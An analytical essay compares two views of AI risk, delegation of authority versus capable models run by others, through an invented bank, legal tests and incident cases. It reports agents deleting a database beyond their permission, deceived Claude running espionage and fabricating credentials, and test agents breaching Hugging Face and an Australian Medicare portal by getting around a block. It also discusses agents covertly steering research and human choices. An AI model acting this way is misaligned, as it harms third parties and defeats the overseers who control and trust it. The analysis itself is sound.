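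Air Canada had authorised the chatbot to answer questions, not to change its refund policy. But a customer can't easily tell an answer about the policy from the policy itself, so the chatbot could still commit the airline to paying hundreds of dollars at a time. Compensation could undo this harm, though it took 15 months. In February 2023, an employee had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem to update the chatbot. After the ruling, Air Canada said it would comply, and the chatbot appeared to be disabled, according to an Ars Technica report reproduced on downes.ca.

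The ruling is a weak precedent. National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication, doubts that small-claims courts will set the rules on companies' liability for AI. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* says the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. Still, the tribunal's reasoning about who is responsible to the customer would apply equally to a chatbot built on an outside model.

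This responsibility is harder to bear with an outside model because someone else can change it. If the bank lets a clerk release payments of up to £500, it relies on the clerk's past work, and the same clerk keeps doing the job. If a provider replaced a model overnight, the bank's evidence would be about a model it no longer uses, but customers harmed by the new one would still complain to the bank. A filter can also send individual cases to a different model, as happened with Fable 5.

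One remedy is to limit the permission to a particular version of the model. When the version changes, the model goes back to advising until it passes the bank's tests again. This works only for changes the bank knows about. For other changes, the bank has to rely on limits in its own software that the provider can't alter, such as a £500 cap in its payment system.

### Tests from administrative law

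*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) looks to American administrative law for rules of delegation. Congress gives powers to agencies that know more than it does but may drift from the purposes it set, and courts have spent decades deciding when this is acceptable. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, but several of the legal tests also suit the invented bank.

When Congress delegates authority to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it. A bank's instruction to a model to handle small payments sensibly would fail this test. If the bank instead told the model to hold small payments that match a list of patterns and release the rest, it could judge the model's decisions against that instruction.

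The "major questions" doctrine requires Congress to delegate authority explicitly on matters of great significance. If software followed the same rule, PocketOS's token could not have been used to delete a database, because nobody had explicitly authorised it for that. Railway's systems instead treated a permission that didn't mention deletion as allowing it.

An agency also doesn't make the final decision on how far its own powers extend. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of the laws that empower them. PocketOS's agent, by contrast, in effect interpreted its own permission when it guessed that the deletion would affect only a test area and went ahead. If a separate program had checked each command against a list, the agent would not have had to interpret its permission.

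Agencies must also explain their decisions, and courts insist on the true reasons rather than plausible ones written later. When asked, the agents at SaaStr and PocketOS produced remorseful explanations, which newspapers called confessions. But a model can write a convincing account of a mistake without a record of what caused it, so these explanations are weaker evidence than a log made as the agent worked. Caputo thinks that monitoring a model's reasoning and examining its internal workings might eventually give people more assurance than they get from human officials.

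Written reasons help because other people can check them. In the Air Canada decision, a person set out the arithmetic and made two small mistakes that any reader with a calculator can find. Moffatt's two fares add up to C$1,640.36, not the C$1,630.36 that the tribunal used, and the reduced fare for the first flight comes to C$464.23, not C$474.23. Correcting both would have raised the damages by C$20.

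The last test is participation. American agencies usually have to announce a proposed rule and consider the public's comments, partly because the people affected know things that officials don't. The bank's customers could probably tell it which small payments are urgent. But they can't comment on a delegation they have never heard of, and many companies publish little about their use of AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found that 32% of the world's 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk in their public documents, though some may manage such risks privately.

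Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law often fits AI badly. For an outside model, the fit is worst where the provider is involved, because the bank can demand reasons from the model for each decision but usually can't demand them from a provider that has recently changed the model.

### Setting direction and authorising steps

Pistillo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority that can be delegated to AI in AI research. Authorisation, the final decision that people often associate with delegated authority, means approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as starting a costly training run or releasing a model. Direction-setting is less visible and means deciding which questions to investigate and which experiments to run.

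At the bank, a model would set direction if it decided which payment patterns deserved attention. It would have the power of authorisation if it could close accounts or raise its own £500 limit. The bank could require a person to decide every account closure and still let the model choose which customers that person considered.

In AI research, people still hold most of the authority to decide and act. They set the general direction, and senior staff decide whether to train and release models. In one Anthropic project cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful role was to set the direction. The paper warns that agents with hidden aims could steer research towards models that are harder for people to monitor, and that reviewers would be less likely to notice this in a research plan than in code.

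A person's approval may be a weak safeguard if the agent prepared the options. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. How concerning this is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway.

The paper recommends that AI companies list the decisions they will never delegate, report every case in which an agent makes one anyway, and send their approvers deliberately bad proposals to see how many they reject. Anthropic is considering a requirement for human approval of certain decisions but hasn't said which. The invented bank could reserve just three decisions, which are closing accounts, changing the model's limits and switching off the monitoring.

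Keeping a list of decisions that need human approval gets harder as the model gets faster. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions are waiting for a person around 80% of the time. In a 100-minute session, the model would work for 20 minutes, so doubling its speed would save 10 minutes, while removing the person would save 80. As the model speeds up, the remaining approvals take up a larger share of the session, and a company whose rivals have dropped theirs will be tempted to do the same.

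These figures come mostly from the AI companies' voluntary reports. Apollo Research, which does similar work itself, also wants independent assessors to examine how companies delegate. Its distinction between direction and authorisation is still useful, because a bank that tracks only who signed off each case will miss who chose the cases.

### Legal limits

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts delegation by giving people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

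Article 22, which the court interpreted in the SCHUFA case, would probably cover closing a customer's account but not holding a £200 payment for a day. Even when the article applies, the bank could often delegate the decision, as long as the customer could reach a person with the power to change it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design systems for these uses so that people can understand, override and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee them. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other safety laws. Even then, the duties might not apply to the bank's model, because the entry on credit scoring excludes systems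 that detect financial fraud.

In 2026, California banned firing decisions made solely by AI. But a manager who signed 40 AI-recommended dismissals in an hour would exercise little more judgment than the bank's hurried investigators do.

### The bank delegates its small payments

Suppose the bank now lets the model decide 8,000 small payments a day, with the 24-hour wait to keep them reversible. Its 50 investigators fully check the other 2,000, which are larger or harder to reverse. As before, 100 of the model's 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and a full check catches 80% of errors. If 70 of the 100 errors fall among the payments that people check, they catch

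70 × 80% = 56,

and 44 pass. Hurried review of all 10,000 caught only 20. The new scheme does better as long as more than 25 of the errors fall among the 2,000, since 80% of 25 is 20.

That threshold treats all errors as equally serious, which defeats the purpose of delegating only small cases. For example, an error might cost £200 on a small payment and £10,000 on a large one.

| Scheme | Small errors passed | Large errors passed | Daily cost |
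|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried review of all 10,000 | 24 | 56 | £564,800 |
| Model decides 8,000, people check 2,000 | 30 | 14 | £146,000 |

Delegation lets through six more small errors and 42 fewer large ones, and costs about a quarter as much. At these prices it would be cheaper even if only one of the 100 errors fell among the large payments. The comparison leaves out the 24-hour wait that thousands of innocent customers would face. It also assumes that someone has time to correct mistakes. If 20 customers a day complained about wrongly held payments and each complaint took 12 minutes, handling them would take four hours of an investigator's day.

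The bank chose the scheme because evidence showed that 70 of the model's 100 daily errors fell among the large payments, which people review. The provider could then update the model so that it still made 100 errors a day but only 20 fell among the large payments. Investigators would catch 16 errors a day instead of 56, and 84 would get through instead of 44. A manager who counted only the errors caught would think the model had improved enormously.

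To tell the difference, the bank would have to keep checking some of the payments it had delegated. If investigators fully checked a random 200 of the 8,000 payments each day, they would find about six errors in the ten days before the update and about 16 in the ten days after it.

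## The argument that the main hazard is handing over authority

When the invented bank's provider updated the model in the last example, the errors that got through rose from 44 a day to 84. If the bank had used the same model only to draft internal emails, the update would have cost it almost nothing. Comparisons like this support a general argument about outside models:

1. A model affects an organisation chiefly through what the organisation lets it decide or do.
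2. Greater capability without authority does limited harm.
3. An organisation controls the authority it grants, but not what others build.
4. So the main hazard is delegation.

The argument appeals to managers because they can act on it. A bank can't stop another company training a more capable model, but it can refuse to let any model release more than £500.

Very simple software can also do great harm if it has enough authority. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on its servers but missed one, which still held an old, unused function. Knight's system could trade without waiting for anyone's approval. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that the system sent more than four million orders to the market while trying to fill 212. The firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes.

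### Wiener, Weizenbaum and later versions

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, anticipated this kind of accident in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that people may lose control of a machine even if they are able to understand it, because by the time they have worked out what it is doing, it may have finished. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine they can't interrupt should first make very sure that its purpose is the one they want.

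Wiener supports only part of the argument. He also worried about machines that learn, and gave the example of a draughts program that learned to beat the man who wrote it. On his account, capabilities such as speed and learning make it dangerous to hand over authority, because they leave people less chance to take it back.

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was dismayed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people shouldn't give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them. His examples included the work of judges and psychiatrists, which he thought required wisdom that comes from living a human life. He also complained that American officers in Vietnam had let computers they didn't understand effectively choose which hamlets to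 bomb.

A more accurate computer would weaken Wiener's objection but not Weizenbaum's. If a model sentenced criminals more consistently than any judge, Weizenbaum would still say that it should not sentence anyone. His view fits some decisions much better than others. Few people would think that ranking payments requires wisdom, but closing a customer's only bank account might.

More recent authors explicitly separate intelligence from authority. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capabilities from its power to change the world, and think people should concentrate on controlling the power. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Sienicki and Sienicki similarly reject the idea that advanced intelligence leads directly to human extinction. They argue that whether an AI could cause extinction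 on its own depends on conditions such as its autonomy, its access to outside systems, its ability to keep operating and the weakness of the safeguards around it.

### An adviser whom everyone obeys

Suppose a company uses a model to advise on 1,000 decisions a year about staff, prices and suppliers. The model can't sign anything, and managers may reject whatever it recommends, but its advice is so good that they accept it 998 times. A rival company lets the same model make all 1,000 decisions itself. Only the rival has given the model formal authority, but the results differ in at most two cases.

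If authority means formal permission, this example refutes the claim that models affect organisations chiefly through the authority they receive. A defender of the argument would answer that real authority is the kind that matters, and that the adviser has it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) takes a similar view, defining delegation as adopting an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in an important decision with little checking, comparison or thought. Under this definition, asking a model for background information isn't necessarily delegation, but acting on its answer without checking may be.

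The broader definition makes the first step of the argument hold but weakens the third. A company can withhold formal authority by writing a policy, but real authority builds up without anyone granting it, as busy managers stop reading the alternatives. The company in the example might sincerely tell its board that it has delegated nothing. An organisation controls only the formal authority it grants, but the hazard comes from both kinds.

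The invented bank could still try to measure how far its staff defer to the model. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest looking at how often people adopt a recommendation that conflicts with their earlier view. The bank's investigators might judge 500 payments without the model, see its recommendations, and then decide. If they disagreed with the model on 50 payments and switched to its recommendation on 45, they would have deferred in 90% of the disagreements. That could be sensible if the model was nearly always right. But if it was right about only 25 of the 50, at least 20 of those switches were mistakes.

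Nobody yet knows how common such deference is outside experiments. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most studies of people consulting AI about health, law or money measure willingness or self-reported use, which doesn't show that people are widely handing over their judgement.

### A sealed model and a model with one reader

The claim that capability without authority does limited harm is easiest to defend for a model that nobody consults. Even the most capable model in the world, which might be able to design a new drug or bring down a bank, would do neither if it ran on a computer in a locked basement with no network connection and no users.

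In another version of the example, the model's only user is a dishonest employee at the invented bank. The model has no access to the bank's systems and can only answer questions. The employee asks it how to steal from dormant accounts. A weak model suggests a method that the bank's controls would catch, but a strong one finds a gap that nobody at the bank had noticed, and the employee uses it to take £2 million. Neither model has any authority, so the difference in harm comes entirely from capability.

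A crude formula makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that

harm = capability × authority.

If harm is capability multiplied by authority, a model with no authority does no harm, however capable it is. But once someone acts on its answers, its authority is above zero, and a tenfold increase in capability means ten times the harm. The formula gives no reason to worry only about authority, because reducing either factor reduces the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against applying a single multiplication to every kind of risk, since people can cause severe harm by misusing a system that has little autonomy.

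Defenders of the argument have a good reply in the case of the employee, because the theft required access to the accounts that the bank had granted. If the bank's software had limited every transfer from a dormant account to £500 and required a second person to approve it, even an excellent plan might have failed. Limits on authority can work whether a person or a model thought of the plan, as long as carrying it out requires something the organisation controls. However, an outsider with the same model may not need the bank's permission for anything.

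### Systems that answer and systems that act

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several forms a very capable AI could take. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues broad goals without waiting for commands. An oracle seems safest because a person has to read its answer before anything happens.

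Bostrom didn't think this made an oracle harmless. Its answers could manipulate the reader, and whoever controlled it could use good answers for bad ends. He suggested that even an oracle nobody trusted could be useful for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions. If an oracle answers "83 and 97", a single multiplication confirms it.

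For many of the questions that organisations ask, checking a model's answer takes as long as working it out without the model. An investigator at the invented bank, for example, needs 12 minutes to check the model's judgement that a payment is innocent, the same time he would need without it. A person who reviews the model's answers then offers much less protection, and may end up accepting 998 recommendations out of 1,000.

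Bostrom's distinction therefore doesn't separate harmless systems from harmful ones, since the adviser that people obey and the model the dishonest employee uses are both oracles. It still shows where a person could intervene. A bank employee who receives the answer "release this payment" can wait, ask a colleague or ring the customer. How much this helps depends on whether someone has the time and knowledge to do it.

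The distinction also applies more to how people set up a language model than to the model itself. A model's output is text, and it becomes an action when other software carries it out. The PocketOS database was deleted because an agent program turned a model's output into a command and Railway accepted it. A customer can often turn an oracle into a genie in an afternoon by connecting it to a tool. This supports the view that organisations control an important part of the hazard, but it also means a decision to use a model only for answers is easy to reverse.

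### Whether restraint survives competition

An organisation that keeps people in charge of its decisions might lose its customers to a competitor that doesn't. The essayist Gwern Branwen made a strong version of this objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He was responding to the proposal that developers could make AI safe by building only tools, which inform people and leave all actions to them.

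Branwen gave two reasons why this wouldn't last. An agent has an economic advantage because it doesn't have to wait for a person. It can also become better at giving answers, because it can choose what to look at, run calculations, search for more data and decide when it has seen enough. If the invented bank's model could open linked accounts whenever it found something odd, it would probably rank payments better than a model that saw only what the bank sent it. If the bank forbade this, it would give up accuracy as well as speed.

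The speed advantage can be large, since Anthropic's own Claude sessions spend most of their time waiting for a person. The market has also moved in the direction Branwen expected. AI companies now sell agents, and most of the British financial firms surveyed have deployed some. But those firms mostly use agents to support decisions that people still make, so they haven't yet given up the restraint that he thought competition would remove.

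#### Who pays for the errors

One reply is that mistakes cost money too. Suppose that the bank's 50 investigators cost £3 million a year. When they check the 2,000 larger or riskier payments, they catch 56 wrong recommendations a day, each of which would have cost £10,000. A competitor that dismissed its investigators would save £3 million a year, but the extra errors would cost

56 × £10,000 × 365 ≈ £204 million.

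No sensible competitor would remove its investigators if it had to bear the whole cost of the resulting errors. But when a bank releases a criminal payment, much of the harm falls on other people. If the competitor bore only 1% of the cost, its errors would cost it £2 million, and it would still gain £1 million overall by removing the investigators. It would keep them only if it bore more than about 1.5% of the cost.

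Whether firms keep exercising restraint can therefore depend on who is liable. Since October 2024, for instance, British payment firms have generally had to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, so both have a reason to check. Money laundering is harder to address this way because the victims of the original crime may never learn which bank moved the money, so the law relies more on fines.

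As models improve, the cost of their errors also becomes a weaker reason to keep people in their roles. If a better model made only a hundredth as many errors, the annual harm would fall from £204 million to about £2 million. Even a bank that bore all of that harm would then save money by dismissing its investigators. By this measure, dismissing them would also be right, because their checks would cost more than the mistakes they prevented.

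#### Rules and slow adoption

Regulation can remove the advantage of skipping a check by requiring everyone to make it. American rules adopted in 2010 require brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach an exchange. The rules didn't prevent Knight Capital's loss, although they already applied to the firm, which paid a $12 million penalty for breaking them. But competitors couldn't lawfully gain speed by skipping the controls. The controls are mostly automatic, because no person could approve orders that quickly. Competition may therefore remove people from decisions and still leave room for limits that software can apply in a fraction of a second.

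Organisations also tend to adopt automation slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to argue that AI will spread through safety-critical work much more slowly than its capabilities improve. Self-driving cars fit their account. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, after one had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and California had suspended Cruise's permits. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, outlasted both.

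Waymo's cars carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, although the company was cautious and took longer to remove the human driver. Liability, regulation and fear of accidents can make organisations delegate carefully, but they give no reason to keep a person involved once the machine is clearly better at the job.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that careful delegation could still end in catastrophe. In its scenario, people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in one role after another. Each replacement may make sense for the organisation that chooses it. No AI seizes power, and no single advance in capability is decisive.

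The argument depends on the premise that large institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can buy elsewhere and citizens can vote a government out. If a company needs no workers and a state can function without its citizens' labour, these threats become much weaker.

The bank's investigators provide a check of this kind, although the bank did not hire them for that purpose. Suppose a government improperly asks the bank to freeze the accounts of 200 of its critics. Some investigators might refuse, resign or call a newspaper. A model might also refuse, but that would depend on how the provider had trained it and whether the bank could switch to another. The calculation of error costs does not include this check, so a bank that dismissed its investigators because the model made fewer mistakes would lose it without having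 considered its value.

Delegation by many organisations can have other effects that none of them would notice alone. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno identify three: people's decisions could become more alike, people could get worse at deciding for themselves, and they could absorb values that developers had built into the models. To see the first effect, suppose that three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse the same borrower

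10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of the time.

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers, and their errors are independent. A good borrower then has a 0.1% chance of being refused by all three. If the lenders all rely on the same model, with the same 10% error rate, and accept its answers, that chance rises to 10%. Even if they switched to a more accurate shared model that wrongly refused only 5%, a good borrower would still be 50 times as likely to be refused by all three as when the lenders decided independently. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno don't think this outcome is inevitable, because different models, different instructions or a distrust of algorithms could keep decisions varied.

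An organisation that limits the authority it gives to AI does little on its own to prevent a gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this loss as an unintended result of many systems acting together. In the pathway it models, AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. Much of the remedy would then depend on how society introduces AI and provides for people's needs, which are matters for governments more than for a bank's risk committee.

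The scenario is much more speculative than the failures at Knight Capital or PocketOS. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this scenario and a similar one, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stopped while people were still better than AI at some essential work, they would keep the bargaining power that comes with it.

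Delegation also doesn't have to be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing over decisions leads to permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic means of taking them back, such as effective rights to decide, alternative systems, and institutions able to change the arrangement. The bank could delegate 8,000 payments a day and take back control of them tomorrow, as long as it kept its points system and some investigators who knew how to rank payments. If it let both go, the delegation would be much harder to reverse.

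### How experts rate the loss of human agency

The conclusion that delegation is the *main* hazard requires a comparison with everything else that could go wrong, and the earlier steps of the argument don't provide one. They show at most that delegation is the hazard an organisation can do most about. Storms might sink more of a shipping company's ships than bad loading does, even though the company controls only the loading.

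*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. One was loss of human agency, defined as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

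For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* gives the question, which asked how likely each level was over the next five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. The levels ran from 1, negligible, to 5, catastrophic, which meant for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An expert who gave the five levels 10, 20, 30, 20 and 20 points would produce an average severity of

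(1 × 10 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 30 + 4 × 20 + 5 × 20) ÷ 100 = 3.2.

Loss of human agency was not among the five risks with the highest averages.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

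The researchers also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and loss of human agency again missed the top five. Overreliance on AI, a closely related risk, came eighth among these concerns but only twentieth for severity. Even so, the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including loss of agency, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

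These ratings are evidence against the claim that delegation is the main hazard, at least over five years. They are weaker evidence about the longer term, when gradual disempowerment would do most of its damage. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because people would neglect it during the five years when they could still prevent the worst outcomes. The expert also feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to "just turn it off".

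The rankings are also less exact than the table suggests. The experts rated only risks in which they claimed expertise, so 127 were eligible to rate loss of agency and only 84 to rate weapons and cyberattacks. Differences between the ratings may therefore partly reflect who gave them. Saeri and colleagues note that their severity scale may make a cyberattack easier to picture than a slow social change, and that specialists in AI risk often give higher probabilities of disaster than skilled forecasters do. Delegation could also contribute to harms that the experts rated under other headings. For example, an agent with too much access could make a cyberattack worse, and the experts might have attributed the damage to the cyberattack alone.

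The experts rated competition much higher than loss of agency, which suggests that many of them take seriously the pressure Branwen described. They also thought that practical, cost-effective measures by governments and organisations would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics from about 17% to 7%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that regulation, liability and compulsory insurance would make safety less of a competitive disadvantage. But the experts weren't asked which measures would work, and they may have had quite different ones in mind.

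## The argument that the main hazard is the models' existence in other hands

A bank that gives no model any authority can still suffer from one that somebody else runs. If the invented bank banned outside models tomorrow, went back to its points system and enforced the ban perfectly, a criminal could still use a capable model to look for flaws in its payment software. The rival to the delegation argument starts from cases like this:

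1. Capable models that others run can harm an organisation that uses none.
2. The organisation's own restraint doesn't remove that exposure.
3. The exposure grows as the models become more capable.
4. So the main hazard is the models' existence in other hands.

If this is right, organisations that work hard at limiting their own models are putting much of their effort into the smaller problem.

### Three intrusions

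#### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a handful of cases. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

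The group chose the targets, supplied the tools and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people approved each important step. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. The spies kept a person in charge of the important decisions, as advisory use requires, but that oversight did not protect their victims.

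Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Later models may need less checking.

The attack didn't depend on the victims using Claude. Anthropic's account is the main evidence for the campaign, and the company can see only how people use its own models. Other groups may have done the same with other companies' models without anyone reporting it.

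#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its network. The company didn't know whose agents they were. Five days later OpenAI identified the models as its own, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to test how well they could hack. Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, reports that an internal model OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the breach. Hugging Face couldn't have bought that model, tested it or read its terms of use.

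Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had altered the public models or datasets on its site. It had not given OpenAI's models any authority, but the intruders got in through its own software, which automatically processed datasets that strangers uploaded. In a sense this was also delegation, but to ordinary software, and Hugging Face was able to fix the flaw itself.

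OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the AI attack on Hugging Face on 26 August (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The behaviour behind the intrusion had appeared in OpenAI's research systems in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by the agents, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The agents also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and into a user's account at another service.

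#### The Medicare portal

Another of OpenAI's agents had already broken into an Australian government website, though nobody knew it yet. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent had internet access and lacked some of the safeguards on OpenAI's public models. After it failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, it broke into an old portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

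Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents that the government gave to parliament. The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after searching through billions of runs by its agents. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. The whole delay was therefore

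54 + 29 + 9 = 92 days,

and OpenAI was responsible for the 29 days between its own discovery and the email. It told ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* that it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts".

The agent obtained aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The government ordered a rapid review and has published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on OpenAI and ministers for accounts of what the agent did.

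Services Australia had not delegated anything to the agent. The agency ran a public website that could block requests, and the agent got around the block.

### Whether the exposure grows with capability

The three cases establish the first two premises, since none of the victims could have prevented the harm by using AI more cautiously. The third premise is about the future, and the evidence for it comes mainly from tests. Anthropic reports that evaluations showed models' cyber security abilities doubling in six months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that the best public model completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best one 18 months earlier. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that a full attempt cost about £65.

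Cheap attempts matter even if most of them fail. Imagine a gang with £65,000 to spend on attacking the invented bank, where each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. If skilled people charge £6,500 an attempt, the gang can afford ten, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

At £65 it can afford 1,000, and the chance rises to

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To get back to 1%, the bank would have to make each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed.

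This calculation overstates the danger, because a thousand attempts by the same model would probably face the same defences. The £65 also paid for an attempt that no public model could finish in March, although by July the two best American models completed a simulated break-in most of the time. The Centre found that models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Hugging Face's experience supports this, since its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intruders, who left more than 17,000 recorded events.

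Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what developers, governments and other institutions can do to control them. They point out that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because the existing safeguards may have been stronger than necessary. An organisation that started with good security and keeps improving it might be no worse off as models improve, but one that doesn't improve its security will be more exposed every year.

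There is some disagreement about how much good security can achieve. *Sovereign by necessity?*, written in August 2026, observes that AI-run campaigns had so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software, and concludes that AI doesn't yet give attackers access where basic security is sound. But it also reports that OpenAI's models found a previously unknown vulnerability on their way to Hugging Face. No update exists for such a flaw, so an organisation can only limit how far an intruder gets after using it.

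### Defenders without the strongest models

Defenders can use capable models too, if they can get them. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the record of the attack, and did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried the leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence was full of real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the analysis also did not send the stolen credentials in the evidence outside the company.

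The safeguards that blocked Hugging Face exist to stop people like the spies of 2025, who got past them by lying. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before they need it. Many organisations lack the machines and staff to do this.

Researchers use the term "trailing-edge" for organisations that run old systems on small budgets and face attackers with better tools, which the organisations cannot adopt for their own defence. *Sovereign by necessity?* applies the idea to whole countries, because another state's export decision can leave a country's defenders with weaker models than its attackers have. The June 2026 suspension briefly put foreign companies that had been using Mythos 5 for cyber defence in this position.

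Britain's AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber capability. If an attacker had the strongest model and the hypothetical bank had only an open-weight one, the attacker might find a difficult flaw in the bank's software that much earlier than the bank could. If the bank then took another month to fix the flaw, the attacker would have had five to eight months to exploit it.

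Attackers don't automatically get the strongest model, and defenders share some of what they find. In July 2025 an AI agent built by Google found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed it before criminals exploited it, and everyone who installed the update benefited, whether or not they used AI. The bank would benefit in the same way wherever it runs widely used software. But outsiders are unlikely to look for flaws in software the bank's own engineers wrote unless they intend to exploit them.

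Financial supervisors have begun to treat this as a problem for every firm. On 31 July 2026 the European Union's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets issued a joint statement on cyber risks from the most capable models. According to Mondaq (2026), the authorities call on national supervisors to take a consistent approach and set out measures to help financial firms prevent, detect and manage attacks. They also describe their oversight of critical technology suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

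The statement gives some support to the existence argument, because a bank that used no AI would face many of the same attacks. But it draws on existing rules, which govern only financial firms and their important suppliers. European financial supervisors can require a bank to keep its software up to date, but they have no comparable power over a foreign intelligence service, or over a developer that supplies no financial firm and whose test agents escape.

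### Delegation by somebody else

In all three cases, somebody had given a model tools and considerable freedom. The spies connected Claude to hacking software. OpenAI reduced the safeguards on its models, told them to hack, and let the evaluation continue after an alert. It also gave its research agent access to the internet. Defenders of the delegation argument can therefore say that delegation was still the hazard, but that it harmed someone other than the party that delegated.

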